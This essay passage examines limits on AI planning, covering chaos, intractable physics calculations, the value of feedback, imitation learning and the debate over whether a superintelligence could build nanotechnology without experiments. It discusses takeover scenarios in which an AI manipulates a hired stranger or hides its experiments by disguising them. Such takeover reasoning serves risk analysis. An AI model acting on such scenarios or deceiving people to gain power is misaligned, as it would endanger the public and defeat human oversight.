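Manipulation requires much less than predicting a person's brain. A shopkeeper who cuts a price cannot say which passers-by will come in, but can be fairly sure that sales will rise. A swindler who writes to a thousand people needs only a few to reply. Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* point out that ordinary people already manipulate one another without such predictions. AI Impacts itself notes that an unpredictable system may still be controllable if someone can correct it quickly enough.

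Yudkowsky's scenario needs someone to assemble the materials, but it doesn't matter who, so the unpredictability of individuals is not much of an obstacle to that step. Chaos would be a much bigger problem for a plan that needed a specific person to do a specific thing on a specific day, with no second try.

### Does intelligence help with long-range strategy?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use unpredictability to argue against a different fear, that AI systems with long-term goals will outmanoeuvre humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields. But events become less predictable the further ahead anyone looks, until a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. Intelligence should therefore help most with medium-term problems, and its advantage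 should shrink as the horizon grows.

Barak and Edelman compare two companies. One has a human chief executive (CEO) who uses AIs as engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. People can check an AI engineer's design on its merits, but the value of an AI CEO's strategy would show only after years, and the strategy might involve sacrifices that the AI couldn't explain, like a chess program giving up its queen. They doubt that such strategies work in a world much less orderly than chess, and expect people with short-term AI tools to compete successfully against an AI with long-term plans.

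They support this with data on Swedish men, which Dal Bó and colleagues took from the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
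| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the CEOs of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information well, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

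The test could not have shown that, because its scale runs from 1 to 9, and a 9 is only two standard deviations above the average of 5. Most leaders do fall short of the top score, but CEOs' scores rise with the size of the company, as one would expect if intelligence helped. The data also describe who gets these jobs, which depends on ambition, charm and connections as well as ability. We can't tell from them how well a mind far outside the human range would do the work.

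Critics of the essay made the more basic objection that chaos destroys information about the details of a system's future but often leaves its statistics and slowly changing variables predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January. A government can estimate how many 18-year-olds it will have in 15 years by counting the three-year-olds now. Wealth and technology have also grown for long periods without settling into a fixed pattern, so a planner can aim to accumulate resources without knowing exactly how events will unfold.

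Defenders of the essay answer that simple rules capture such trends about as well as sophisticated ones, so extra intelligence adds little. That is true of counting three-year-olds, but discovering which variables change slowly can be difficult. Meteorologists took a long time to learn that gradual temperature changes in the tropical Pacific affect rainfall across much of the world, which now lets them say something useful about a season months ahead. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. This may well be true of politics and war.

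*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos would also show that humans cannot plan. It argues that the real question is how much predictable structure people have left unused. This is a fair challenge to inferring from chaos alone that AI could gain little. The hurricane results show that people had left some of this structure unused even in a field they had studied intensively, though nobody has a comparable measurement for business or politics.

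Barak and Edelman are right that a plan that depends on a long chain of particular events, each provoking the next, will probably break down however clever the planner is. But intelligence could still give a substantial advantage in long projects, because a planner can break a long project into shorter problems, prepare for several outcomes and build on things that change slowly. Much of the advantage might come from solving each short problem better.

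Their argument is also little reason to worry less about a text-only model that writes a dangerous technical plan. They count designing a bridge and writing software as short-term tasks, and they expect AI to surpass people at hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. They also say that people will misuse AI, and set that risk aside only because their essay is about something else.

### Calculations too large to run

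A planner may know all the relevant facts, face no chaos, and still be unable to finish the calculation. An example from one sceptical argument is the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Physicists have known the equation behind it, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926.

Solving that equation exactly is hard because electrons repel one another, so a physicist cannot work out where each one goes separately. The calculation needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. Suppose the physicist divides space into a coarse grid with ten points along each of its three dimensions. One electron can be at any of 1,000 points, two electrons have a million possible arrangements, and each further electron multiplies the total by another 1,000. N electrons on a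 grid with K points per side need K³ᴺ numbers. For the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, the physicist would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers before starting the calculation, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. A common quick method, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around any point as if they formed a uniform cloud. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW grows with the fourth power. If a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with LDA and 100 minutes with GW, the times grow like this:

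| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. GW does much better, but in a 2006 comparison with experiments even a very careful version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which is one of the simplest crystals.

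Sceptics apply this argument to Yudkowsky's scenario. To build working nanotechnology at the first attempt, an AI would have to predict how newly designed proteins behave together as machinery, which is much harder than predicting the shape of one protein. If even one necessary prediction takes too much computation, the plan fails. A superintelligence might find better approximations than physicists have, but nothing guarantees that an approximation exists that is both accurate and practical to compute.

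Nothing rules out a good approximation either. The usual reply is that good approximations often suffice, and that people are poor at judging in advance how good they can become. Exactly simulating how a protein folds looked just as hopeless, but AlphaFold, an AI system that learned from known protein structures, predicts many proteins' shapes well without doing so. A problem can also be intractable in general but easy in the particular case someone needs.

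Some plans need more accuracy than others. A 10% error in the band gap may ruin a design that needs light of one exact colour but make no difference to one that only needs red. Physicists already use rough calculations to discard most of a long list of candidate materials before anyone makes and tests the rest. A planner without a laboratory can't do that final test, so it must leave a wider margin for error or choose a better-understood material.

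Neither side has shown which calculations the nanotechnology scenario needs, or how accurate they must be. The sceptics' case is stronger for that scenario than for most physical goals, because the scenario requires machinery nobody has built. By contrast, someone who wants to make a red LED can choose a material whose band gap others have already measured.

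## What exactly does feedback add?

A planner can correct for much of the unpredictable error in a plan by checking results along the way. Suppose a ship sails 100 legs, and on each one the wind pushes it about 1 km to one side or the other at random. If the crew never check their position, some of these errors cancel out and the rest accumulate. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of legs, so the ship ends about 10 km (√100) off course. If the crew check after every leg and steer back, only the last leg's error of about 1 km remains.

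Feedback helps even more when the errors all point the same way. If a steady current carried the ship 1 km north on every leg, the ship would end up 100 km off course without corrections. A crew that corrected after every leg would again end up about 1 km off, even if they did not know about the current.

Retrying failed steps has a similar effect. The earlier 20-step plan, at 90% per step, had a 12% chance of success. Suppose someone notices each failure and tries that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the plan succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The retries add only about two attempts on average.

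The 82% figure holds only if a failed step does no lasting damage, the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and the people doing the work notice every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, the plan succeeds 32% of the time.

A planner who expects no feedback could tell people to do every step twice in case the first attempt fails. That works for applying a coat of paint, but pressing a light switch twice leaves the lamp as it was.

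### How much is an observation worth?

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on what observation can add. They asked how far a controller, meaning anything that acts on a system to steer it, can reduce the system's entropy. Entropy is the uncertainty about which state the system is in, measured in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has three bits of entropy, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which state it is in. If the states have unequal probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p.

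Their theorem is:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy a controller removes when it observes the system before acting, ΔH_open is the most any controller could remove without observing, and I is the information the observation provides. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example works like a lamp with a switch. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can press the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make either state more likely, so ΔH_open is zero. Looking once gives it one bit of information, and it can then make sure the lamp is off.

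For a planner that receives no information, I is zero, so it can do no better than the best action chosen without observing the system. More intelligence may help it find that action but can't replace observation. Touchette and Lloyd also proved that choosing at random between several actions doesn't help.

This is a serious limit only if the available actions are like the light switch. If the lamp had a separate "off" button, the controller could press it without looking, and the lamp would end up off whether or not it had been on. Many physical processes work like that button. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and molten metal takes the shape of the mould. A clever planner without feedback would look for such processes, so it might do much better than the navigation example suggests.

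Chaotic systems are the opposite case, because uncertainty grows whatever a blind controller does. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the growth. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation and used small corrections to hold it near a target from step 50 to step 150, which a single good measurement at the start would not have allowed. The system became unstable again as soon as they switched the controller off.

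In the longer paper, ΔH_open is explicitly a maximum over every possible starting state of knowledge, which matters when a planner lacks a small piece of information that would unlock a powerful action. For example, a panel of 100 scrambled switches might have a reset function behind one of 1,024 possible codes. A controller that types one code blind will almost certainly achieve nothing. Learning the code takes ten bits and lets the controller reset all the switches, which removes 100 bits of entropy. The theorem permits this because a controller that already knew the code could have reset the panel without observing the switches.

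The theorem also concerns only certainty about the outcome, and the destination of a ship that reliably reaches the wrong port has low entropy too. In addition, the theorem covers only a single observation followed by a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak because it leaves out what a controller can infer by combining current and earlier measurements.

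### Plans that branch and plans that don't

Computer scientists who study planning distinguish conformant plans from contingent plans. A conformant plan is an open-loop plan that must reach the goal in every situation the planner considers possible. A contingent plan is a closed-loop plan with its branches written out in advance.

Suppose the traveller can reach the farmhouse by a bridge, which is sometimes closed, or by a low road, which sometimes floods, but the two are never blocked at the same time. No conformant plan is certain to work, because either route may be blocked. But the traveller is sure to arrive with a contingent plan, which is to try the bridge and, if it is closed, turn back and take the low road. Observation never reduces what a plan can achieve, since the traveller can ignore what they see.

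Finding a contingent plan can be harder, though. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, compared how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a plan that is certain to succeed exists:

| What the planner faces | Complexity | What an algorithm needs as the problem grows |
|---|---|---|
| A known start and predictable actions | PSPACE-complete | Memory that grows polynomially |
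| Uncertainty, with everything observable | EXP-complete | Time that grows exponentially |
| Uncertainty, with nothing observable | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory that grows exponentially |
| Uncertainty, with some things observable | 2-EXP-complete | Time that grows as an exponential of an exponential |

Planning is hardest when the planner sees only part of the world, as is usual in real life. But planning is no harder when the planner sees everything than when it sees nothing, and is probably easier. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the world, it has 1,024 possible states, and a planner who sees everything only has to choose an action for each. A planner who sees nothing has to track the set of states that are still possible, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such sets. If this planner needs only, say, a 90% chance of success, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough plan exists,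 unless the plan's length is limited.

These are worst cases, and a planner who gets the feedback directly can avoid much of the work. A plan with 20 yes-or-no observations has over a million possible endings. Someone sending the plan by letter would have to prepare for all of them, but a planner on the phone only has to deal with the one that happens.

The value of the branches depends on the problem. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) describes a standard measure called the adaptivity gap, the worst-case ratio between what the best plan achieves with observation and without it. The measure came from a puzzle about filling a bag of fixed capacity with items of uncertain size. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) adds a cost for each item and finds that the gap can then grow without limit.

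It also finds that a little observation can help a lot. The gap between fixed and fully adaptive plans depends on a measure of return on investment. If that measure is 100, then, ignoring constant factors, a plan fixed in advance may get as little as a hundredth of what a fully adaptive plan would, and a plan that can only decide when to stop may get a tenth. A plan that can also skip items as it goes loses only a constant factor, however large the measure is.

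### Three kinds of feedback

Stored feedback comes from other people's earlier trials and reaches the planner as tested recipes or data, such as the measured band gap of a known material. Feedback during execution comes from carrying out the plan while there is still time to change it, as when a ship's crew checks its position. Feedback between attempts comes from a finished trial and improves the next one, as when a baker burns a loaf and sets the oven lower for the second batch.

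A planner who succeeds on the first try had no feedback from earlier attempts at the whole plan, but may have relied heavily on stored feedback and on feedback during execution. The planner may also have tested parts of the plan separately.

A text-only model that writes a plan and receives no further input has only the feedback stored in other people's records. Those records are extensive, but they may not cover the situations that the model's own mistakes create.

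### What stored examples leave out

Researchers have studied this weakness in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation the expert also encountered. If it could always recover immediately, it would make about Tε mistakes in a task of T steps. But a mistake may put it in a situation the examples don't cover, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. A longer task has more chances for a mistake and more steps for an early mistake to ruin, so the total grows roughly with T², with a bound of T²ε.

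With ε at 0.1%, a learner that recovers immediately makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. One that never recovers makes about 4.9 in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200.

This learner gets feedback during execution, since it can see where it is at every step, but it fails because it never learned what to do in the situation it has reached.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's examples and then tries the task itself. The expert labels each situation the program reached with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labeled situations to its data, trains again and repeats the process.

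If the trained program differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. The method also needs an expert who will answer questions for many rounds and a program capable of learning the answers.

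Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because the human drove nearly the same good lap each time and so never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a program that learned only by copying an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and its examples never showed how to get free.

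Asking the expert doesn't always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, methods like DAgger cannot improve on plain copying. In physical control, the errors from copying can grow even faster than the square law predicts. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially when actions vary continuously, as in steering, but at most polynomially when actions are discrete, as in choosing words. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth. But the same paper finds that copying avoids compounding errors if the expert's examples are varied enough. Recordings that include near-misses and recoveries may therefore be much more useful than recordings of perfect performances.

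Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to small language models that fix bugs in real software. A larger model acted as the expert. During training, teacher and student took turns at random, with the teacher doing less as training went on, and the teacher supplied the action it would have chosen at every turn. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved after different kinds of training:

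| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Rewards for the outcome only | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Recordings of the teacher's work | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger did best, but training on recordings alone produced more than 70% of its improvement over the untrained models. Stored feedback therefore helped a lot here, even though it didn't include the students' own mistakes. Outcome rewards did badly partly because they show whether a long attempt worked but not which step went wrong. That comparison is less even, since the reward-trained models had only 293 problems to train on, against more than 2,000 for DAgger.

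### When feedback fails

Late feedback can make things worse. Suppose the ship's position reports arrive two legs late, and the crew steer against each one in full as if it were current. They keep correcting an error they have already corrected. A single 1 km error grows to 2 km on the other side, then 4 km back on the first side, then 7 km on the other. The crew could avoid this by keeping track of the corrections they have already made, but they still could not correct errors too recent to have been reported.

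Noisy feedback can also increase the ship's error if the crew trust it completely. If the ship is typically 1 km off course but the position reading is typically wrong by 3 km, steering by the reading leaves the ship about 3 km off. Touchette and Lloyd's analysis gives the right fraction of the measured error to correct, P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the ship's error and N is the variance of the instrument's. Here that is 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, and correcting by that much reduces the typical error only slightly, to about 0.95 km.

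Misleading feedback is a different problem, because the observer misinterprets it. A sensor that always reports the opposite of the truth is as informative as a perfect one to a controller that reverses its readings. A controller that takes the readings at face value will do the opposite of what it should. Similarly, a crew that mistakes one lighthouse for another will steer carefully towards the wrong place.

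Even prompt and accurate feedback can hurt a planner that forgets what it was doing. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained robots on human demonstrations and varied how many actions the robots carried out before looking again. In a simulated furniture task, robots that remembered only the last two camera frames did best when they looked after every six actions. Those that looked more often tended to line up with a table leg repeatedly without picking it up, since they couldn't tell from two frames how long they had been doing so. With a memory of 16 or 20 frames, robots did best when they looked after every one or two actions.

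When Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with ones that depended only on the current scene, even the forgetful robots did best when they checked the scene constantly. The robots needed feedback because their own movements were slightly inaccurate, although nothing in the tasks was inherently unpredictable.

Feedback doesn't help if the first error is irreversible. If one failure in five ruins the project for good, the 20-step plan's chance of success with retries falls from 82% to 57%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially work by trying everything. They prove that when some mistakes are catastrophic, any algorithm must in general either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.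 If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still become nearly as safe as the mentor.

Past success is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. A process with a 3% risk of disaster per run still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs safely, so 100 safe runs can't quite rule out a risk that high.

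An agent without a mentor can try to avoid irreversible mistakes by declining to act in unfamiliar situations. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove that an agent can learn successfully this way under certain assumptions, including that it already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. But this caution doesn't help a planner whose goal requires an unfamiliar, irreversible step. That planner must either find out beforehand what the step will do or take the risk.

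## Can thinking take the place of experiments?

People usually find out what an unfamiliar step will do by trying it on a small scale. A planner who can't run tests has to predict the result from existing evidence. This often works, as when an engineer picks a steel beam from a catalogue without breaking one first. People disagree about whether it can work for goals nobody has reached before. Most of that debate has been about the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenario, where an AI designs it without a laboratory and a hired stranger assembles it from delivered materials.

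### Would new nanotechnology work first time?

*Contra EY* (2022), a reply that appeared about a week after *AGI ruin*, points out that the scenario assumes the AI will need no trial and error. Some projects that drew on decades of earlier work were fast. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Technologies with little earlier work to draw on took much longer. Mass-produced aircraft came 27 years after the Wright brothers started, and the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic mRNA. The post concludes that an AI, however clever, would need 30 years or more to develop something as new as nanotechnology, because it would depend on people to carry out its experiments.

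These histories show how long people took, not how many experiments they needed. For example, the post counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, and the bomb followed within seven years. Small, quick experiments can also replace larger, slower ones. After their 1901 glider performed worse than they had hoped, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in a few months. So the record supports the claim that new technologies need experiments, but it doesn't establish a minimum of 30 years.

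*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) made a more careful version of the argument a year later. It accepts that an AI could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that someone would still have to run precise experiments in good laboratories, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

One objection is that complicated machines do sometimes work the first time. If an experienced engineer designs a new circuit board and has a factory make it, the board has a good chance of working when it arrives. According to the post, this is possible because manufacturers make chips that behave very predictably when used as specified. The board is new, but other people have already tested nearly every part on it. Molecular machinery has no catalogue of tested parts, so a designer would have to discover how each part behaves,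 alone and next to the others.

Another objection is that the AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws. The post's answer, like that of the sceptics who cite the band gap, is that such simulations are far too large to run. Physicists' own shortcuts, according to the post, often rest on experiments. A commenter answers that a designer needs detailed simulations only for the basic building blocks. Engineers consider the flow of charge when they design a transistor, but ignore it when they connect thousands of transistors into a circuit. This approach would help a great deal if molecular parts behaved the same way when combined, but nobody has measured whether they do.

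The third objection is that biology already contains machines that copy themselves. The post accepts this but argues that an AI would still have to turn living cells into a network that could run software and stay in contact with it, which would take a lot of research. This answers the objection only if the AI needs such a network to keep running without people. The post says there are probably much easier ways to kill everyone, but sets them aside because they would leave nobody to supply the AI with power and computers.

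Finally, the AI might run its experiments in secret or disguise them as something harmless. The post argues that most of what the AI needs to know is specific to nanomachines, so it could not learn this from unrelated experiments. That is reasonable as long as few people work on anything similar. According to the post, the argument should hold for at least several years from 2023, though more automated factories, better robots or further research on nanomachines could weaken it.

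### What AlphaFold shows

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of argument would have wrongly ruled out predicting how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape under many weak forces, and small changes along the way could plausibly alter the result. In 2008, he says, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict that shape. He thought this was the hardest step on the path to nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could predict proteins it had chosen for being easy to predict. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general.

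AlphaFold, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts a protein's structure without a new experiment. According to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), decades of laboratory work had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. Its public database later grew to more than 214 million predicted structures (*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*), about a thousand for every structure anyone had measured.

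But AlphaFold learned from more than 170,000 measured structures, according to *Structural biology*. They came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 scientists have contributed to it.

Yudkowsky is right that complicated physics did not make protein structures unpredictable. But AlphaFold's success supports the sceptics' view that data is needed. It saved biologists an enormous number of experiments because it was trained on the results of the many they had already done. Nobody has a comparable archive of 170,000 molecular machines that records which ones worked. An AI designing such machines would have to extrapolate from measurements of simpler things, and we can't infer from AlphaFold's success how well that would work.

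The second half of Yudkowsky's reply, that a designer can stick to unusually predictable proteins and doesn't have to predict every one, is harder to answer. This was already possible to some extent in 2003, when David Baker's research group designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and its measured structure closely matched the design. The group's software also relied on structures other people had measured, but it didn't need a measured example of the new fold. Choosing predictable parts could therefore save many experiments, though the parts would still have to work together.

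AI has also made progress on some of the limits that sceptics listed in 2022. *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold couldn't determine the shapes of several proteins joined together, but *Structural biology* describes excellent progress on that problem. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that researchers still test AlphaFold's predictions against large numbers of experimental structures, and that they also use AlphaFold to speed up the experiments that determine structures.

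### Learning more from each experiment

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses the general objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It first concedes that a civilisation of very fast thinkers would spend much of its time waiting for experiments, and compares this to a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travelling to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would take an hour and 12 minutes. Even an infinitely fast car would only make the trip three times as fast.

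The site argues that such a civilisation would find ways to wait less. Some, such as finding the answer in old observations and speeding up tests, appeared earlier in *Think Twice*. Another is to replace one slow, reliable test with many fast, unreliable ones. If each test is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time, provided they don't share the same flaw.

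Thinkers can also combine tests and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose one of 1,000 barrels of wine has turned to vinegar, and a chemical test can detect a drop of vinegar in a mixture. Testing the barrels one at a time could take 999 tests. Someone who numbers the barrels in binary can instead make ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, each containing a drop from every barrel with a 1 in that position. The ten results then give the digits of the bad barrel's number. Planning the mixtures this way avoids up to 989 tests, but the other ten are still necessary.

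The site gives the Human Genome Project as a real case of the same pattern. The project's planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods and equipment. People made the measurements much faster by continuing to work on the slowest steps, but they still had to make them, because nobody could have deduced the human genome by reasoning.

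The site gives Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, as a case where thought replaced an experiment. It says the theory was not tested on new data for eight years. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse and found that the sun bent their light as the theory predicted. The site argues that the delay did not hold up real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists tend to discount evidence that came before a theory, since people are good at fitting theories to results they already know. A more honest and careful reasoner could give such evidence its full weight.

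Einstein published the finished theory in November 1915, so the eight years must start in 1911, when he predicted the bending of starlight from an earlier, incomplete version. He predicted about half the correct amount of bending. An expedition set out to test the prediction during an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war prevented the observations. Einstein found the correct figure himself the following year by completing the theory.

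This partly supports the site, because more thought corrected the mistake before any eclipse observation did. But a device built in 1911 that depended on Einstein's number would have failed, even though the number came from one of the best physicists who ever lived. Einstein also had data on Mercury, which astronomers had tracked through telescopes for centuries, and the discrepancy in its orbit was about a hundredth of a degree per century. He could do without the eclipse partly because others had already collected very precise data that happened to bear on his question.

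### Designs that work whichever guess is right

The site's boldest suggestion is that an AI could skip the tests altogether. It could take its ten best guesses about an unknown, work out what to do in each case, and build a device that works whichever guess is true. As an example, the site says engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

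In the best-known case, a test satellite called NTS-2 went into orbit in 1977 with an atomic clock and a correction for relativity that controllers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days and measured the clock's speed from the ground. The speed agreed with Einstein's prediction to within 1%, so they switched the correction on. The satellite would have worked whether Einstein was right or wrong, but only because the controllers measured the clock before choosing the setting. That made the plan closed-loop, though a device with its own sensors could make such a choice by itself.

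Covering every possibility gets harder as the number of unknowns grows, since six unknowns with three possible answers each have 729 combinations. A designer can often cover many of them at once with a safety margin. A rope ten times stronger than necessary will hold whichever estimate of the load is correct. But margins have drawbacks, and an aircraft with wings ten times stronger than necessary might be too heavy to fly. Neither method helps if the truth is something the designer never considered.

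A commenter on *Making Nanobots* quotes Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, on designing with incomplete knowledge. People built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Even now, Drexler writes, nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from the laws of physics. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks. Whether knowledge is sufficient therefore depends on the design, and a clever designer will look for designs that need little. This is a good argument that a planner doesn't have to understand everything first, but it is less help to a planner with no laboratory, because the figures in the table came from breaking samples of steel.

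### What could an AI learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky's confidence in what thought can do goes back to *That Alien Message*, a short story he published in May 2008. In a world where people as clever as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker and transmit a picture of about four million bits, with another following every ten years. From a few pictures, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They later learn to send messages back, get access to the senders' internet and trick one of the senders into mixing materials that assemble into nanotechnology. The senders think so slowly that half a billion human years feel like three days to them, and they never suspect anything.

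Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This is why nobody could be sure of finding the one bad barrel among 1,000 with nine yes-or-no tests, since nine halvings leave about two barrels. But the limit still allows a great deal to be learned from little data. In principle, 300 bits could pick out one possibility from 10⁹⁰, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. He complains that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be close to what humans achieve.

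In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits are useless. Even a very expensive camera records nothing useful with the lens cap on. Once a few frames have shown that an apple falls with constant acceleration, later frames add almost nothing.

The frames also lack the information needed to identify gravity. According to Newton, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other, but in ten seconds this would move each apple only about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a tenth of that because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. So someone who knew only the video would see two objects falling side by side with no visible attraction between them, which looks like evidence against Newton. To measure the attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a lead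 ball of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a shield against moving air.

titotal also lists simpler explanations for the fall. The ground might exert a constant force, for instance, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. This last example is a little awkward for titotal, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed room cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence could certainly get from there to relativity as a possibility.

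Listing a possibility is much easier than knowing it is true, and Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have relativity under consideration. titotal took this to mean that the AI would consider it reasonably likely, since a hypothesis is little use to anyone who can't tell whether to rely on it. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders add that the equations of relativity would fit in a kilobyte and that a photograph also records things like the colour of sunlight. That makes the theory easier to find, but the photograph still has to contain evidence favouring it over other short theories. titotal's two example pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made by programs that contain no relativity.

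On planning, titotal has the better argument, because a one-shot plan has to assume particular facts. But titotal agrees that an AI with the same data as human physicists would have found the same laws much faster, and that no real AI would know as little as the one with the webcam. A language model can read about gravity in a textbook. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read some of the senders' physics papers before they designed anything.

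### How much does extra intelligence help?

The apple is an extreme case, and researchers usually have plenty of data but not all they want. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Economists similarly ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots.

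His list of limits on intelligence includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity and chaos, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. Researchers might invent a test on cells that replaces one on animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. He thinks more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often.

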